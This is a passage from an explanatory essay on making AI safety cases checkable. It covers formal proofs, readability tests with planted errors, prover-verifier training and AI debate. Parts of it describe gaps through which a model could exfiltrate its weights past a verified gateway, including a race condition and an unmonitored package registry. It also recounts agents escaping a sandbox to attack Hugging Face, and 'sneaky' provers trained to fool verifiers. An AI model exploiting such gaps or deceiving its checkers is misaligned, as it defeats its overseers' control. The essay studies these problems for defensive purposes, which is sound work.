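Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two parts. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds told supporters that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". They would still have to convince him that the world model was accurate enough. He would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to get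 accurate enough data about the world. Proving that an AI's answer won't help anyone make a biological weapon would require a formal account of cells, laboratories and the people who read the answer. Dickson concludes that people should be "extremely skeptical" of promises of strong guarantees in the near term.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that a world model doesn't need to be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. Where the modellers are unsure what might happen, they can allow for more possibilities than really exist. With the laboratory's gateway, for example, the engineers don't have to understand the model's psychology, because they can assume it might try to send any message and prove that the gateway still limits the total.

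Supporters also argue that only proof will be good enough against attackers much more capable than today's, and that AI will make proofs easy to produce. They have turned out to be right about the second claim, but easier proofs make the critics' point more important, because most of the work is now in the world model and the specification.

The reply is convincing for harms that somebody can define at a boundary, such as bytes leaving a building or a valve opening too far, but much weaker for harms that depend on how people use what they are told. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket could typically write the method down as a program, but couldn't write down how they recognise their own mother. The same document supports research on formal world models but says that they "remain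 challenging to construct".

One way around this difficulty is to have AI systems learn the world model instead of having people write it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic description of their surroundings as they act, in a form other software can analyse, and correct it when events don't match. In February 2026 this was a "vision" supported by results on separate parts of it. If it works, someone will have to check a description of the world written by an AI system.

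### Proofs about small neural networks

The gateway proof treats the model as a black box. A proof about the model itself would be much more valuable, since it might show that the model never tries to send its weights anywhere. Researchers have proved properties of only very small neural networks.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. The obvious way is to test the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64^4 (about 17 million) lists of four, but more than 10^36 lists of twenty, which is too many for any computer to try.

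A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. If researchers know that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, they can calculate how much the other numbers could affect its output without going through every list. The less of the network they check directly, the more they have to allow for the worst case, so a short proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy than the network has. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 networks and found that a more faithful understanding of the network gave a better guarantee.

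*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this makes a proof a strict test of whether researchers understand a network. Even a persuasive explanation gives a poor guarantee if it is wrong.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Any simple explanation of a network leaves out many small effects with no apparent pattern. Suppose there are 100 of these, each of which can raise or lower the answer by 0.01. If they are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all 100 acting in the same direction, which gives a total of 1. In a large network with many layers, these allowances can grow until the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases. These would be easier to get but less reassuring against a model that searches for the exceptions.

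Their networks had a single layer and lacked some standard components of a language model. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two follow-ups. In the first, from 2024, Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress on a toy problem, with networks far smaller than a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The task also had known right answers, whereas an alignment proof would need a formal definition of good behaviour in place of "the largest number", and nobody has one.

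### Reading the gateway theorem

For the near future, the most realistic safety proofs are about the software around a model. These proofs may be extremely long, but the kernel can check most of that length so that people don't have to. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release that came with a file listing its twelve main theorems, where to find each one and which axioms it used. Anyone checking that the theorems meant what OpenAI claimed had twelve statements to read, rather than 249 pages. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), about a verified component of a cryptographic system, is written mainly to explain both the theorem and its definitions, because a theorem about multiplication is no use if the file defines multiplication wrongly.

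The statements aren't always as short as they look, since each word in them may depend on a definition somewhere else. The laboratory could repair its theorem by getting rid of the subtraction:

```lean
theorem weights_stay_inside (s : Session) :
    s.bytesSent ≤ limit
```

This version needs a real proof, and a gateway that lets everything out would not satisfy it. The proof would probably use an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no step of the program can break. Here, the gateway counts the bytes it has sent. The count starts at zero, and the gateway sends a message only if the new total would stay within the limit, so no sequence of messages can take the count past the limit.

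People with no interest in the proof could still find at least three things wrong with the theorem. For example, someone who knows how the laboratory uses the model could point out that the theorem limits how much data the model can send out in each session, but not in total. At one megabyte a session, sending out the model's 800 gigabytes of weights would take 800,000 sessions. If the laboratory runs 20,000 sessions a day, the model could send out all its weights in 40 days without exceeding the limit.

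The programmer who installed the gateway might know that it handles several messages at the same time, while the proof assumes that it handles them one at a time. Suppose a session has sent 900,000 bytes, and two messages of 100,000 bytes arrive together. The gateway checks both before it updates the count. Each alone would bring the total to exactly one million, which the limit allows, so the gateway sends both and the real total is 1.1 million. The installed gateway can therefore exceed the limit, even though the theorem is true of the gateway modeled in the proof.

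A network engineer would ask what `bytesSent` leaves out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in a sealed-off environment that it had tested and validated. As Kang and Kim recount, the agents got out through the package registry, a service for fetching software and the only component with limited access to the internet, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. If the laboratory's gateway counted only the messages that passed through it, and the model could also reach a registry like that one, the weights could get out even though the proof was valid. To object, the engineer would need to see the definition of `bytesSent` and a list of everything connected to the internet, which together would probably fit on a page.

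## Whether readability can be measured, and what it costs

The network engineer can object to the gateway theorem only if the page of definitions makes sense to an outsider, and the people who wrote it are badly placed to judge whether it does. If readability is going to count for or against a safety argument, someone else has to measure it. Checking what a company has disclosed is fairly easy, but measuring how readable it is requires testing it on readers.

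### Planting errors in a safety case

The most direct test is to plant mistakes in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose someone plants 20 mistakes in the invented laboratory's case, and the reviewers find 16 of them, along with four real ones. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 80% of both. The case therefore started with about five real mistakes (4 / 0.8), and about one is left.

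Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, just as the bad actions that staff planted may have been easy for the laboratory's monitor to spot. With only 20 planted errors, finding 16 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. A reviewer who objects to every line will find all 20, so the testers also need to count how often reviewers object to sound steps.

The time a review takes also matters. The review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* took about four person-months, which few outsiders can spare. But people read faster when they stop checking the argument, so errors found per day would be a better measure of readability than speed alone.

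A cheaper method is to check whether independent reviewers agree about which steps are sound. But they may agree by luck. If two reviewers each approve 90% of the steps at random, they will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). They will also agree if they both fall for the same persuasive mistake.

The share of steps whose evidence outsiders can inspect measures disclosure more than readability, and authors can easily inflate it. If outsiders can inspect the evidence for two of the laboratory's three claims, but not for the data filter, the share is 67%. If the laboratory then splits each of those two claims into ten smaller steps and leaves the filter as one, the share rises to 20 out of 21, or 95%, though outsiders can see no more than before.

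### What safety engineers rely on

Safety engineers have mostly tried to make their safety cases more readable by changing the layout. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) reports that companies typically write them as free text, and warns that such text can be ambiguous and that cross-references interrupt the reader. The best-known alternative is Goal Structuring Notation, which draws the claims, reasoning and evidence as a diagram. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) reports that companies using the notation find it helps people on a project understand the safety argument. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since companies that chose to adopt a notation are likely to think well of it. A fair test would plant errors in an argument, give it to one group as text and to another as a diagram, and count the errors each group found.

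Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. They recruited the interviewees through their own professional contacts. The interviewees mostly relied on checklists, review by colleagues and searches for defeaters, and were wary of methods that calculate a number for confidence.

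Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples from several papers on methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. They had little success, and found some of the results implausible. A simpler score is the share of defeaters, or objections to the argument, that its authors have resolved. But authors who had resolved four out of five could raise and answer fifteen trivial ones, then report 19 out of 20 even though the one serious objection was still unresolved.

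Diemert and colleagues also describe iTest, a method that looks more promising as a basis for measurement. A reviewer breaks the argument into steps and asks four questions about each: is its form proper, are its premises acceptable, is its reasoning acceptable, and does it justify accepting the conclusion? If several reviewers answered separately, their disagreements would show which steps were unclear, but not which reviewer was right.

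### Training a model to be easy to check

Researchers can run larger experiments with AI models, because a model can write thousands of arguments that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems.

The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became better at maths, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. As training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to catch mistakes.

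Kirchner and colleagues then tried a prover-verifier game, which has several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
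3. The researchers train a fresh verifier on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and the next round begins.

Over the rounds of training, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they found these about as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems. The contractors had taken no part in the training, so making solutions readable to a small model also made them readable to people. This worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable, and when it had equal power, it didn't get harder to fool.

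*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the checkable model, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. In their experiment, with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A model trained in a similar way to Kirchner's was right only 22.3% of the time, though Kim and Lee say this may be partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people, so the translations may be no easier for humans to read.

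A translation also needn't give the reasoning that produced the answer. This hardly matters for a maths problem, where a correct proof is enough, but it would matter if a laboratory decided to release a model for one reason, then had an AI write a clearer argument based on another. Reviewers might find no fault in that argument yet learn nothing about how the laboratory makes decisions.

Both experiments relied on problems with known answers. Nobody has thousands of safety arguments already marked right or wrong, so a laboratory couldn't simply train a model to write readable safety cases this way. It also couldn't assume that results from 45-second judgements of school maths would tell it much about how well reviewers follow a safety case they study for a week. Kirchner and colleagues note that researchers who study code have other tests of readability, such as asking people to trace what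 a program does or summarise its purpose. Similarly, a reviewer of the invented safety case could be asked which conclusions would change if the monitor caught 70% of bad actions instead of 98%.

### Readable steps with a flaw nobody can find

The contractors had only a short solution to check. A long argument can take too much work to check even when every step is readable. Researchers ran into this problem with AI debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other attacks the weakest one, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

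In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines this as an argument that both debaters know is flawed, even though neither has enough computation to find the flaw. The judge sees a list of plausible steps and an opponent who can't say which one is wrong. Even when an opponent can find the flaw, explaining it may take too long. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments whose rebuttals are so long that the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

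*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains why some arguments are much harder to check than others. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. If the author says that 66 papers do, but the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be incorrect or not support it. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding such a paper. If the author says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one is enough to make it false, and the critic may have to check all 50.

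The same reasoning applies to safety cases:

| What the author says | Fewest false steps if the conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds a false step |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | About 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| All 200 steps of a safety case are true | 1 | 1 in 200 |
| Any one of three protections is enough | 3 | Certain |

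Kelly's industrial press is safe only if it meets every requirement and is free of every hazard, so a critic may have to check everything. But if a laboratory has three protections and each would be enough alone, the conclusion can be false only if all three claims are false. A critic can then check whichever claim is easiest. The critic must also check that each protection is enough alone, which is doubtful in the invented safety case.

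*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses this idea to design better debate rules, under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided that small errors in the steps don't change the conclusion much. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the honest debater's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on the opponent's.

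Li and colleagues removed both limitations in October 2026. Under their rules, the critic can win immediately by showing that the author's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the critic picks one step at random, the author breaks that step down further, and they repeat this until a person can judge what remains. If the critic has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false step at each level, the chance of catching a false claim after three levels is at least

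(1/4)^3 = 1/64

Repeating the debate 190 times raises this to about 95% and requires 190 human judgements. With 99 smaller claims at each level, checking everything would require 99^3, or 970,299, judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if the debaters can ask for a person's verdict but can't use any knowledge of how people reach verdicts.

These are theorems about ideal debaters and a judge whose verdicts define the right answer. Results with real judges are mixed. As Kirchner and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people didn't help judges who were short of time, while Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who was dishonest half the time. Researchers also find it hard to imitate a person supervising a much more capable AI. They either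 hide information from the judge or use a weaker AI as the judge, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out problems with both.

### Asking AI models to judge safety research

Because human reviewers are slow and scarce, laboratories may want AI models to score safety arguments. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) works towards automatic review of assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. A related test, published in August 2026, gives some idea of how well models judge safety research.

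In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of people in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 49% overall, but 68% for preferences that the researchers then held with strong confidence. The 68% can't be the result of one partner giving in to the other, because it compares people who hadn't talked to each other.

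The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, only narrowly better than chance. The other models did no better than guessing.

Baig and colleagues also let some of the models reason for longer, but only Fable 5 improved consistently. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test, where it scored one proposal at a time.

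Some of the models' mistakes would be serious in a reviewer. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A reviewer with this bias might overrate a safety case that answered every item on a regulator's form.

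However, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Models do much better when researchers can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models and human experts design experiments for eight AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The uncertainty is large, but the model was ahead even at the low end of the interval.

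Laboratories have good reason to test AI reviewers with planted errors, because the testers know the right answers. If a laboratory only checked whether reviewers agreed with its own experts, it might reject one for finding something the experts had missed.

### Writing for the score

Rewarding people or models for readable arguments can make the arguments more persuasive without making them more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues tested an extreme version by training provers rewarded only for convincing a verifier. They counted an attack as successful when fewer than 20% of a prover's solutions were correct. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to these attacks until the fourth round.

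The sneaky solutions in the main experiment also became harder to catch. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single subtle flaw, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The contractors judged them less accurately as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues call this part a pilot study with design flaws.

Authors can also make an argument more readable by leaving things out. Suppose the invented laboratory has a difficult analysis of the model's internal workings, which suggests that some of the 200 failures were deliberate. If the laboratory omits it, the safety case becomes shorter, reviewers finish sooner and agree more often, and they may find a larger share of the planted errors. Every score improves because the laboratory has hidden the best reason to doubt its conclusion. The laboratory may also leave out difficult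 evidence in its favour, which would make its case look weaker than it is.

One remedy is to write the argument in two layers. Diemert and colleagues describe a method by Hawkins and colleagues in which a short main argument gives the reasons the system is safe, and a separate argument, linked to each step, gives the reasons to believe that step. Most readers can stop at the main argument, and specialists can go on to the more difficult second layer. Testers would then score the main argument for readability and ask a specialist whether it omits anything important from the second layer. The specialist would also have to ask about evidence that may be missing from both.

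### A score or a minimum

Even an accurate measure of readability can do harm if a company averages it with scores for an argument's other merits. Suppose the company compares two methods of producing safety arguments. The first reaches correct conclusions 80% of the time, but reviewers find only 30% of the errors planted in its arguments. The second is correct 60% of the time, and reviewers find 90% of the planted errors. If the company weights both figures equally, the second method averages 75 and the first 55, although the second is wrong twice as often. The second might still be the better choice if reviewers catch most of its wrong conclusions before anyone acts on them, but the average doesn't show whether they do.

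Setting a minimum for readability avoids this trade-off. The evaluator could require that reviewers find at least 70% of planted errors within five days, then judge the passing arguments by their evidence. The Ministry of Defence's definition similarly requires a safety case to be both comprehensible and valid, so extra clarity can't make up for bad reasoning. Likewise, in the debate designed by Li and colleagues, an author loses if the argument is too sensitive to error but gets no bonus for staying far below the limit.

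A test with only 20 planted errors can't reliably show whether an argument meets the minimum. An argument in which reviewers would find exactly 70% of errors in the long run would fail 39% of the time by chance, and one with a true rate of 55% would pass 13% of the time. Planting more errors would make the test more reliable, but a short safety case with 100 mistakes in it would be nonsense. The testers would have to plant a few errors at a time in several copies and give each copy to different reviewers, which would make the test more expensive.

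A minimum readability score could also rule out a correct argument that nobody knows how to simplify. For a mathematical proof, the evaluator could apply the minimum only to the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions, and use a proof checker's kernel to verify the rest. No kernel can check a difficult statistical analysis. The laboratory could pay specialists to repeat the analysis from the original data, but it would have to show them the data.
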